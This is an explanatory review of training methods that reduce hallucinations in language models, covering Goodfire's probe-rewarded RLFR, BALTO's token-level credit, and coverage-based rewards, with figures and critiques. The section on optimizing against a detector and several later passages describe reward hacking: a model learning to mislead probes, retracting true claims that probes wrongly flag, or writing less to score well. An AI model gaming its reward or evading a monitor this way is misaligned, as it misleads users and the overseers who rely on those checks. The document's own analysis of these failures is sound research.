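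The software still needs a rule for searches that find nothing. Deleting every claim it can't confirm will remove true but obscure details that a reader may have wanted most, but keeping unconfirmed claims will leave in some invented citations.

Correcting an error requires both the exact span and the right answer. A detector score of 0.9 on "1949" means the year is probably wrong, but the correct year has to come from a search or from the model's own memory, and a year recalled from memory may also be hallucinated. The model can also retract the claim without replacing it. A training method called RLFR teaches models to write both retractions and corrections in the text.

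## Training a model with a hallucination probe as its reward

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to write better corrections and retractions, but every attempt needs a score. Checking millions of attempts by web search would be slow and expensive, so RLFR ("reinforcement learning from feature rewards") gets the scores from probes on a model's hidden states. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, introduced the method in *Features as Rewards* (February 2026) and tested it on Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open 12-billion-parameter model from Google.

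### Four probes

Gemma wrote about 77,000 long answers to prompts from Obeso and colleagues' LongFact++ set. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out nearly 5 million checkable spans, from single names to whole clauses, and looked each one up on the web twice. It found 65.5% supported and 22.9% not supported. For the other 11.6%, it lacked evidence or its two verdicts differed. Goodfire counts only the "not supported" spans as hallucinated, whereas Obeso and colleagues also count the uncertain ones.

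The researchers then showed Gemma each of the 1.14 million hallucinated spans and told it that a grader had flagged the span as possibly false. Gemma could *maintain* the claim, *correct* it by supplying the right fact, or *retract* it without supplying one. It maintained 39% of the claims, corrected 48% and retracted 13%. According to Gemini, only 15% of the corrections fixed the error without adding a new one, while 69% of the retractions withdrew the right part of the claim.

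Goodfire used all these verdicts to train four probes on Gemma's hidden states.

| Probe | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Localization | whether a token belongs to the same checkable span as the token before it |
| Classification | whether a span is hallucinated |
| Correction | whether a correction fixed the error |
| Retraction | whether a retraction withdrew the right part of the claim |

All four are small networks with attention, so they can learn more complicated patterns than a linear probe. The classification probe takes a whole span as input, so it can't classify a date until the model has finished writing it. It had an AUC of 0.94 on spans whose boundaries Gemini supplied.

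### What earns a reward

In each round of training, the current model writes answers to LongFact++ prompts. A frozen copy of the original Gemma reads them, and the first two probes flag spans that score at least 0.7. The model then writes 32 responses, or *interventions*, for each flagged span. The frozen copy reads these too, and the correction or retraction probe scores them. Each training step uses 32,768 scored interventions, and the full run has 360 steps.

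The probe's score is one of three terms that Goodfire multiplies together:

reward = legible × substantive × probe score

Frozen Gemma reads the text and scores each of the first two terms as 0 or 1. A substantive correction has to identify what was wrong and give a specific replacement. If the model wrote that a scientist did her work at Berkeley and then corrects this to "elsewhere", the reward is 0 even if the probe's score is high. The implementation also has other rules, such as giving illegible text −0.2 and keeping probe scores between 0.1 and 0.95.

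Good retractions are easier to write than good corrections, because the model doesn't need to know the right answer. Without a counterweight, it could learn to retract everything. Goodfire therefore sets a target of 60 corrections for every 40 retractions and lowers the reward for retractions when there are too many:

retraction reward = 0.65 × (probe score − λ)

new λ = old λ + 0.2 × (share of retractions − 0.4)

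If 70% of the interventions are retractions, λ rises by 0.06. Once λ reaches 0.3, a retraction with a probe score of 0.9 receives a reward of 0.39, which is less than the reward for a correction with a probe score of 0.5.

After 60 steps of training, the model correctly retracted 50% of the hallucinations that the probes detected and fixed only 3%. After 360 steps, it retracted 36% and fixed 17%. The target matters because, although the total hardly changed, more readers would get the right fact instead of a disclaimer. If the trained model kept to the 60:40 target, a little over a quarter of its corrections worked, compared with 15% before training.

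Training favors interventions that receive higher rewards than others in the same group, as in GRPO, the method Dong and colleagues used. The reward applies to the intervention, not the false claim that prompted it. Another method, BALTO, instead assigns verdicts to tokens of the answer itself. Goodfire first tried ordinary fine-tuning on the graded corrections, but this raised the share of errors fixed by only about 2% to 4%.

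### Where the 58% comes from

In use, the probes scan an answer until they flag a claim. The model writes an intervention, the software inserts it after the claim, and the model continues from there. The reader sees both the mistake and the correction, as in one answer that calls Babe Ruth a "12-time World Series champion", then adds "...actually, let me check that" and gives the correct number, seven.

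Goodfire's headline result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations on 999 new prompts, using *best-of-32* sampling. The model writes 32 interventions for each flagged claim, and the software finds the most common action among them, such as "retract". It then keeps the intervention with the highest probe score among those with that action.

The table gives averages per answer, calculated from Goodfire's detailed results. "Resolved" means the model fixed or correctly retracted a hallucination. "Damaged" means the probes flagged a true claim and the model then contradicted or withdrew it. Small discrepancies come from rounding.

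| System | Hallucinations written | Resolved | True claims damaged | Errors left | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | – | – | 17.5 | – |
| Original model, probes and in-text interventions | 13.0 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 12.0 | 31% |
| Trained model alone | 15.8 | – | – | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained model, interventions kept out of the text | 15.8 | 5.0 | 1.3 | 12.0 | 31% |
| Trained model, in-text interventions | 9.7 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 7.6 | 57% |
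| Same, best of 32 | 9.6 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 7.4 | 58% |

Training alone lowers the number of hallucinations from 17.5 to 15.8, which accounts for 10 of the 58 percentage points of improvement. Running the trained model without the probes would give only this part of the improvement, which is a side effect because the reward only covers interventions.

The largest part, 35 points, comes from later text, because the model writes 9.6 hallucinations per answer instead of 15.8 when interventions are in its context. The interventions themselves contribute the last 13 points, resolving 3.1 hallucinations but damaging 0.9 true claims.

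The original model already achieves a 31% reduction with the same probes and in-text interventions, so more than half of the headline reduction doesn't require reinforcement learning. About 26 of those 31 points come from improvements in later text, even though it resolved only 21% of the hallucinations it was asked to address. Training adds roughly 25 points, and best-of-32 sampling adds one or two more.

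Goodfire suggests two reasons why later text improves. Correcting an early mistake may prevent others that would have built on it, and the interruptions may make the model more careful in general. The original model's results favor the second explanation, since the later text improved even though most of the model's interventions failed to resolve the error. Inserting similar remarks after randomly chosen claims would be a good test of that explanation.

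The model also makes slightly fewer claims when the text contains interventions (59.1 per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original model). About 25% of the trained model's claims are hallucinated when it runs alone, so 4.3 fewer claims would account for only about one of the six hallucinations that disappear from later text.

Counting retractions as successes makes the reduction look somewhat more useful than it is. In one example, the model wrote that the European Commission blocked Siemens from buying Alstom's railway signaling business in 2005. It then said it wasn't aware of a blocked acquisition that year and told the reader to check. Gemini graded this as a correct retraction, but the reader doesn't learn that the deal was blocked in 2019.

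### The monitor in use

With in-text interventions, the two detection probes had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.56. They raised about six alarms per answer, roughly one of them false.

One false alarm among about 50 non-hallucinated claims is a false positive rate of about 2%, which is much stricter than the 10% in Obeso and colleagues' main results. Goodfire's monitor also had to find the spans itself. However, its precision benefits from a second check. If an alarm matched none of the hallucinations Gemini had marked, Gemini searched again and could still count the alarm as correct. The recall figure excludes errors that only this second search confirmed.

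Of the 9.6 hallucinations per answer in the best setting, the probes missed about 4.2, and the model failed to resolve another 2.3. Even perfect interventions would leave the 4.2 that the probes missed.

### What the rewards cost

Goodfire spent $3,818 computing rewards for the first 300 training steps, based on 12.43 hours on 128 GPUs at $2.40 per GPU-hour. Goodfire estimates that Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064, or 90 times as much, assuming one search request per intervention at $35 per thousand requests. The Gemini estimate includes only search fees, so the true cost would probably have been higher.

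The comparison also leaves out the cost of the labels needed for the probes. Gemini checked nearly 5 million spans twice, in batches of up to ten, and graded about 660,000 interventions. Assuming one search per request at the same fee, this labeling would have cost at least $58,000. Including that cost, the probes would make the first training run about five or six times cheaper, rather than 90 times. Further runs on the same model could reuse the probes, so the cost advantage would grow with each run.

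Gemma could instead grade its own interventions in writing, which would be cheaper. Goodfire compared this with the probes by having the original model write 256 interventions for each detected hallucination. A single attempt resolved 17% of the hallucinations. Choosing among the 256 by Gemma's written scores raised this to 22%, and by the probes' scores to 34%. Obeso and colleagues likewise got better results from probes than from asking models to judge their own sentences.

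### Effects on other abilities

The trained model performed about as well as the original on most of ten standard benchmarks. The largest drop was on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, from 69.2% to 67.2%. Science and math scores changed by a point or less. The math results are weak evidence because the original model scored only 23.3% on MATH in Goodfire's tests, far below the 83.8% Google reports. Goodfire attributes such gaps to differences in prompting and in how the test software extracts answers. If the test failed to count most of the model's correct answers, it could also have failed to detect a decline.

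Without in-text interventions, the trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it didn't reduce its hallucinations simply by saying less. When Gemini compared 999 pairs of answers for accuracy, completeness, clarity and specificity, it chose the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time, which is indistinguishable from an even split.

Those comparisons used answers without inserted interventions, so they don't show whether people would like the text the full system produces. In about 3% of answers, the interventions derailed the model. When asked about the Supreme Court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, it began with a successful correction but later wrote that it knew of no such case. It then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had just written. Goodfire expects a more capable model and training with interventions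 already in the text would solve this problem.

### Optimizing against a detector

A model rewarded by a detector may learn to satisfy the detector without becoming more truthful. In RLFR, Goodfire runs the reward probes on the frozen copy, whose hidden states depend only on the text it reads, so the model can't raise its reward by changing its own hidden states to hide errors. It could still learn to write text that misleads the probes.

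Several of Goodfire's tests bear on whether the model learned to mislead the probes. The share of detected hallucinations that the model resolved in a single attempt rose from 17% to 52% during training, as graded by Gemini with web search. If the model had learned only to mislead the probes, Gemini's grades should not have improved this much. The detection probes' recall was also almost the same on the trained model's hidden states (61%) as on the original model's (62%). When the reward probes picked the best of 32 interventions, the model resolved about 55% of detected hallucinations whether the probes ran on its own hidden states or the frozen copy's.

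Goodfire also argues that the probes must still be informative after training because the software can use them to choose among interventions. But choosing the best of 32 raised the trained model's success rate only from 52% to 55%, compared with 17% to 31% for the original model. The smaller gain could mean either that the trained model already writes most of what the probes reward or that their scores have become less reliable on its text. Goodfire acknowledges that longer training might teach the model to evade the probes.

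One change does look like the model learning to satisfy its reward at the expense of the truth. When the probes wrongly flagged a true claim, the original model maintained the claim about 38% of the time, but the trained model almost never did. Maintaining a claim earns no reward, and Goodfire trained the two reward probes only on interventions about hallucinated claims, so the probes saw no examples of the model wrongly "correcting" a true one.

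This matters little when hallucinations are common, because the interventions resolve 3.1 errors per answer and damage 0.9 true claims. As with SingProbe-Med, the balance would be worse for a model that hallucinated less. If the model hallucinated a quarter as often and the other rates stayed the same, the interventions would resolve about 0.8 hallucinations per answer and damage at least 0.9 true claims, not counting any improvement in later text. Rewarding the model for maintaining true claims might prevent this damage.

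The quality of the reward matters too. In an earlier version of the project, Goodfire used Gemma's written judgments as the reward, and the model hallucinated more after training. The researchers attribute this to Gemma's poor ability to tell good interventions from bad ones. They didn't repeat the experiment with the final method because of the cost.

*Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) uses a related design to train a system that retrieves documents and answers questions about them. A frozen detector estimates the risk of hallucination from the activity of attention heads, and the reward combines a penalty for this risk with the word overlap between the answer and a reference answer. The overlap term gives the model another reason not to write for the detector alone, since an evasive answer would have low overlap and lose reward. Long biographies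 rarely come with a reference answer, so RLFR has to rely on its requirement that interventions be substantive.

### The same model as teacher and grader

Gemini 2.5 Pro labeled the data used to train the probes, then counted the hallucinations and graded the interventions in the final test. If it tends to accept a certain kind of false correction, those corrections could earn rewards in training and also count as successes in the test. Goodfire's researchers checked more than 500 labels and grades by hand, which would probably have exposed major failures, but they don't report how often they agreed with Gemini. Having people or an unrelated model grade the finished answers would be a stronger test.

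Only claims that Gemini labels "not supported" count as hallucinations, so the number of hallucinations also falls if the model replaces a claim that a search can refute with one that a search can neither confirm nor refute. The detailed results give the total number of claims and the number of hallucinated ones, but not the number of uncertain ones.

The overall reduction was 57% to 59% across three random seeds. But Goodfire tested RLFR on only one model, which hallucinated more than a quarter of its claims when told to include as many details as possible. All the test prompts came from LongFact++, so the results don't show how much RLFR would help a model that makes fewer mistakes or answers ordinary requests.

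## Training with claim verdicts assigned to single tokens

RLFR rewards a model's corrections, so it does not directly discourage the false claims that prompted them. Training can also make the false parts of the answer itself less likely, but it is difficult to decide which words to penalize.

### One score for a whole answer

Ordinary GRPO compares each answer's reward with the rewards of the rest of its group and gives every token in the answer the same advantage. Suppose a model writes eight biographies of the same person, and the reward is 1 for an answer without errors and 0 otherwise. Four answers have no errors, so the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5. One of the other four has 100 tokens, and its only mistake is a four-token birth date. Its advantage is (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1, so training makes all 100 tokens less likely, including the 96 that aren't wrong.

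A token-level reward can penalize the date alone. The last column shows how BALTO, a method for training on token-level verdicts, would assign credit.

| Tokens in the answer | Number | Answer-level advantage | BALTO's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong date | 4 | −1 each | −1 each |
| True claims | 40 | −1 each | +0.1 each |
| Everything else | 56 | −1 each | 0 |

*BALTO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured this mismatch on FinLLM-Eval, a set of financial questions with source documents. On average, 2.77% of the tokens in a Qwen3-8B answer were hallucinated, but 94.7% of the groups of eight answers included at least one answer with an error.

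The misplaced penalties partly cancel out. A correct nationality gets −1 in the flawed biographies but +1 in the error-free ones, while the wrong date always gets −1. With enough samples, answer-level training can therefore single out the date, but the signal is noisy.

A model can also score well by saying less, and more samples don't fix this. If each claim has an independent 5% chance of being false, an answer with five claims is error-free 77% of the time, and one with 20 claims only 36% of the time. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) rewarded an 8B model only for answers without unsupported sentences, and its answers became much shorter within a few training steps. They had to add a penalty for very short answers.

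### How BALTO assigns credit

Fine-Grained RLHF, a 2023 method, rewarded segments of an answer separately. BALTO assigns rewards to single tokens. BALTO trains models to answer from supplied documents, so a verifier can check each claim by reading those documents.

The model writes eight answers to each prompt. A larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, extracts the checkable claims from each answer and compares them with the document. For each false claim, it also quotes the smallest part that is wrong. Software finds the quotation in the answer and labels the tokens:

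- −1 if the token is responsible for a false claim
- +1 if it belongs to a true claim
- 0 in all other cases.

In an example from the paper, an answer contains the claim "total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024", and only the percentage is wrong. The tokens of "11.4%" get −1 and the rest of the claim gets 0. Penalizing the other words would discourage the model from discussing 2024 revenue at all, while rewarding them would make it more likely to start a sentence that it had just completed incorrectly. If the verifier can't isolate the mistake, the whole claim gets −1.

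BALTO then balances the credit within the answer:

advantage of a token in a true claim = N⁻ / N⁺

Here N⁻ is the number of tokens labeled −1 and N⁺ the number labeled +1. Hallucinated tokens keep an advantage of −1. In the biography, each of the 40 true tokens gets 4/40 = 0.1, so the positive advantages add up to 4 and cancel the date's total of −4. This is meant to shift probability from false statements to true ones without making the whole answer less likely. But the formula has no upper limit, so in an answer with 40 hallucinated tokens and four true ones, each true token would get +10.

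Answers without errors get no credit, so the model gains nothing by padding a correct answer with safe facts or by writing an evasive answer that makes no claims. The evasive answer would have received the full reward under the binary reward in the first example.

The last step is a clipped objective of the kind used in GRPO. For each labeled token with advantage A, the software computes the ratio r of its new probability to its old one:

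objective = min(r · A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.28) · A)

The clip function replaces values of r below 0.8 with 0.8 and values above 1.28 with 1.28. Once the probability of "1949" has fallen by 20%, reducing it further doesn't improve the objective. The same is true of raising a true token's probability by more than 28%. These limits apply to one batch of answers at a time, so the changes can add up over many batches. The software averages the objective over the labeled tokens in each answer, then over the eight answers.

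Lowering the probability of "1949" makes other years more likely, but the credits don't indicate which year is right. When the model answers from a document, it can usually copy the right year from there. In a biography written from memory, the probability might move to another wrong year. Li, Guo and colleagues suggest using retrieved evidence to extend BALTO to such answers, but they haven't tested this.

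### BALTO's results

Li, Guo and colleagues trained and tested Qwen3-8B separately on FinLLM-Eval, on RAGTruth, and on ConFiQA, whose documents deliberately contradict known facts. They compared BALTO with three other methods that used the same verifier. Two were answer-level versions of GRPO, one with a binary reward and one that rewards the share of claims that are correct. The third, FSPO, also rewards the share of correct claims, but flips the sign of the advantage for true claims in low-scoring answers and for false claims in high-scoring ones.

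In the table, the first number is the percentage of answers with no hallucinated claim. The second is the percentage with at least as many claims as the original model's answer.

| Training | ConFiQA | RAGTruth | FinLLM-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2 / – | 40.4 / – | 34.6 / – |
| GRPO, binary reward | 92.8 / 93.5 | 89.8 / 55.6 | 90.2 / 39.1 |
| GRPO, share of correct claims | 94.5 / 95.2 | 92.0 / 73.8 | 91.7 / 51.1 |
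| FSPO | 94.8 / 97.3 | 73.1 / 84.9 | 59.4 / 82.0 |
| BALTO | 97.5 / 96.2 | 98.4 / 71.1 | 92.5 / 57.9 |
| BALTO, no credit for true tokens | 91.3 / 92.2 | 86.0 / 64.0 | 78.2 / 36.1 |
| BALTO, fixed credit of 1 for true tokens | 76.3 / 90.2 | 72.2 / 89.8 | 49.6 / 77.4 |

BALTO has the highest share of error-free answers on all three datasets, and it also leads with Qwen3-4B and, on the two datasets tested, with Llama-3.1-8B. Its lead is 6.4 points over the better version of GRPO on RAGTruth, but only 0.8 points on FinLLM-Eval. The FinLLM-Eval percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 133, so the test set may have 133 answers, in which case BALTO's lead there is a single answer. The paper gives no error margins or repeated training runs.

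An unchanged model would score somewhat above 50% on the claim counts, not 100%. This is because if two answers come at random from the same model, each has at least as many claims as the other at least half the time. BALTO's 57.9% on FinLLM-Eval may therefore mean that the 8B model's answers contain about as many claims as before. The 4B model's 42.1% on the same dataset is more worrying, since it suggests that this model's answers contain fewer claims.

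The verifier that supplied the training labels also graded the final answers. In a check of 90 samples, human annotators agreed with 81.3% of its "hallucinated" verdicts, so nearly one in five of the claims it penalized was supported. A model could raise its score by avoiding wording that the verifier tends to reject by mistake.

Two other tests don't depend on this verifier. DeepSeek-V3.2 compared BALTO's answers with those of the three competitors on RAGTruth and FinLLM-Eval. The competitors won fewer than half of the comparisons in 11 of 12 settings, although ties may count against them. On the MT-RAG benchmark, BALTO scored 28.4 on ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with reference answers, compared with 26.3 for the better GRPO version and 23.6 for the model before training.

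### Rewarding the model for saying more

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the single answer-level score but adds a reward for coverage. It builds a checklist for each question from facts the model can already state. The original model answers the question eight times, and a verifier checks the claims against Wikipedia. The supported claims go on the checklist, except for duplicates and unimportant details.

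The preferred version of their reward gives a weight of one quarter to the share of checklist facts that the answer covers, one quarter to how accurately it covers them, and one half to a truthfulness score for all the claims. A small model trained on the verified claims produces the truthfulness score. Smaller terms control length, format and general quality.

They tested the parts of the reward separately on Qwen2.5-14B. On LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, training on the truthfulness score alone raised precision from 0.44 to 0.72 but cut recall from 0.66 to 0.37. With the full reward, precision was 0.55 and recall was 0.68. On two other benchmarks, training on the truthfulness score alone didn't reduce recall, but a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's in only 37% and 15% of comparisons, so quality fell there too.

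Wang and colleagues use a rubric that lists what a good answer to each question should contain. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each write a list, and a third model merges them into at most 25 points, marked as required or optional. The combined reward is:

reward = 0.5 · G + 0.4 · C + 0.1 · P

G is 1 if every factual sentence is supported and 0 otherwise. C measures coverage of the rubric, with optional points counting only after the answer covers all the required ones. P is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the original model. Because the terms are added, one unsupported sentence lowers the answer's score by half a point but doesn't remove its credit for coverage.

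The table shows results, averaged over two judges, for Qwen3-4B on FACTS Grounding, a test of long answers based on supplied documents. The last column is calculated from the first two, assuming that errors are independent and all answers are of average length.

| Reward | Answers without unsupported sentences | Factual sentences per answer | Rubric coverage | Implied error rate per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
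| No training | 44% | 9.5 | 60% | 8.3% |
| Support only | 81% | 4.6 | 43% | 4.4% |
| Support, rubric and preference | 58% | 15.4 | 75% | 3.5% |
| Rubric only | 25% | 28.4 | 85% | 4.8% |

The model trained only for support appears much more reliable in a count of error-free answers, but it may be no more accurate per sentence than the model trained on the combined reward, which writes over three times as many factual sentences. The calculation is rough, because the true error rate per sentence would be higher than the calculated rate if errors cluster in a few long answers. Still, it shows how much of an answer-level score can come from length.

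A coverage reward based on a rubric can require a fact that the model never learned, which may encourage the model to invent one. Li, Wang and colleagues' coverage reward uses a checklist of only facts that the model has already stated correctly, so it avoids this problem but can't teach the model anything new. BALTO removes the reward for silence and compensates true claims in flawed answers, but it doesn't reward coverage, so nothing pushes the model to add a point that it left out.

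### Whether the gain comes from the tokens

Unlike GRPO, BALTO assigns credit to single tokens, balances that credit, ignores words outside checkable claims, and gives error-free answers no credit. Assigning credit to single tokens can't by itself explain BALTO's lead. Token-level penalties without credit for true tokens scored 3 to 14 points lower than the better GRPO version on all three datasets. FSPO, which also adjusts credit within the answer, produced far fewer error-free answers than either GRPO version on RAGTruth and FinLLM-Eval. The balancing rule seems to matter at least as much as where the credit is placed.

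One experiment isolates the effect of placing the penalty precisely. When Li, Guo and colleagues penalized whole false claims instead of only the words at fault, the share of error-free answers on FinLLM-Eval fell from 92.5% to 82.4%, and the share with enough claims fell from 57.9% to 46.8%. This is good evidence that locating the error within the claim helps, though it comes from one model and one dataset. Neither BALTO nor the two studies of coverage rewards compares token-level with answer-level credit while keeping everything else the same.

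Li, Guo and colleagues also give a proof that BALTO's updates are less noisy if the number of hallucinated tokens is less than half the square root of the answer's length in tokens. The 100-token biography meets this condition because it has four hallucinated tokens and the limit is five. But if 2.77% of the tokens are hallucinated, only answers shorter than about 325 tokens meet it, so the proof doesn't cover many long answers.

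Token-level training also depends on accurate labels. When the researchers randomly removed 20% of the −1 labels, the share of error-free answers on FinLLM-Eval fell to 87.5%. When they relabeled 20% of the true tokens as hallucinated, it fell to 76.5%. They conclude that false alarms do more damage than missed errors, but the two changes didn't affect the same number of labels. In the biography, the first would remove about one of the four deserved penalties, and the second would add eight undeserved ones.

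A trained detector could supply such labels with less compute than a 35-billion-parameter verifier. Min and colleagues suggest using TokenHD's scores as token-level rewards but report no training run that does so. They used the scores to choose among ten new solutions to each math problem that GPT-4o-mini had first answered incorrectly. This gave a correct answer 35.2% of the time, compared with 25.8% for a majority vote. However, the best selection rule used only the lowest token score in each solution, so the result doesn't show that the scores locate errors well enough to train on.
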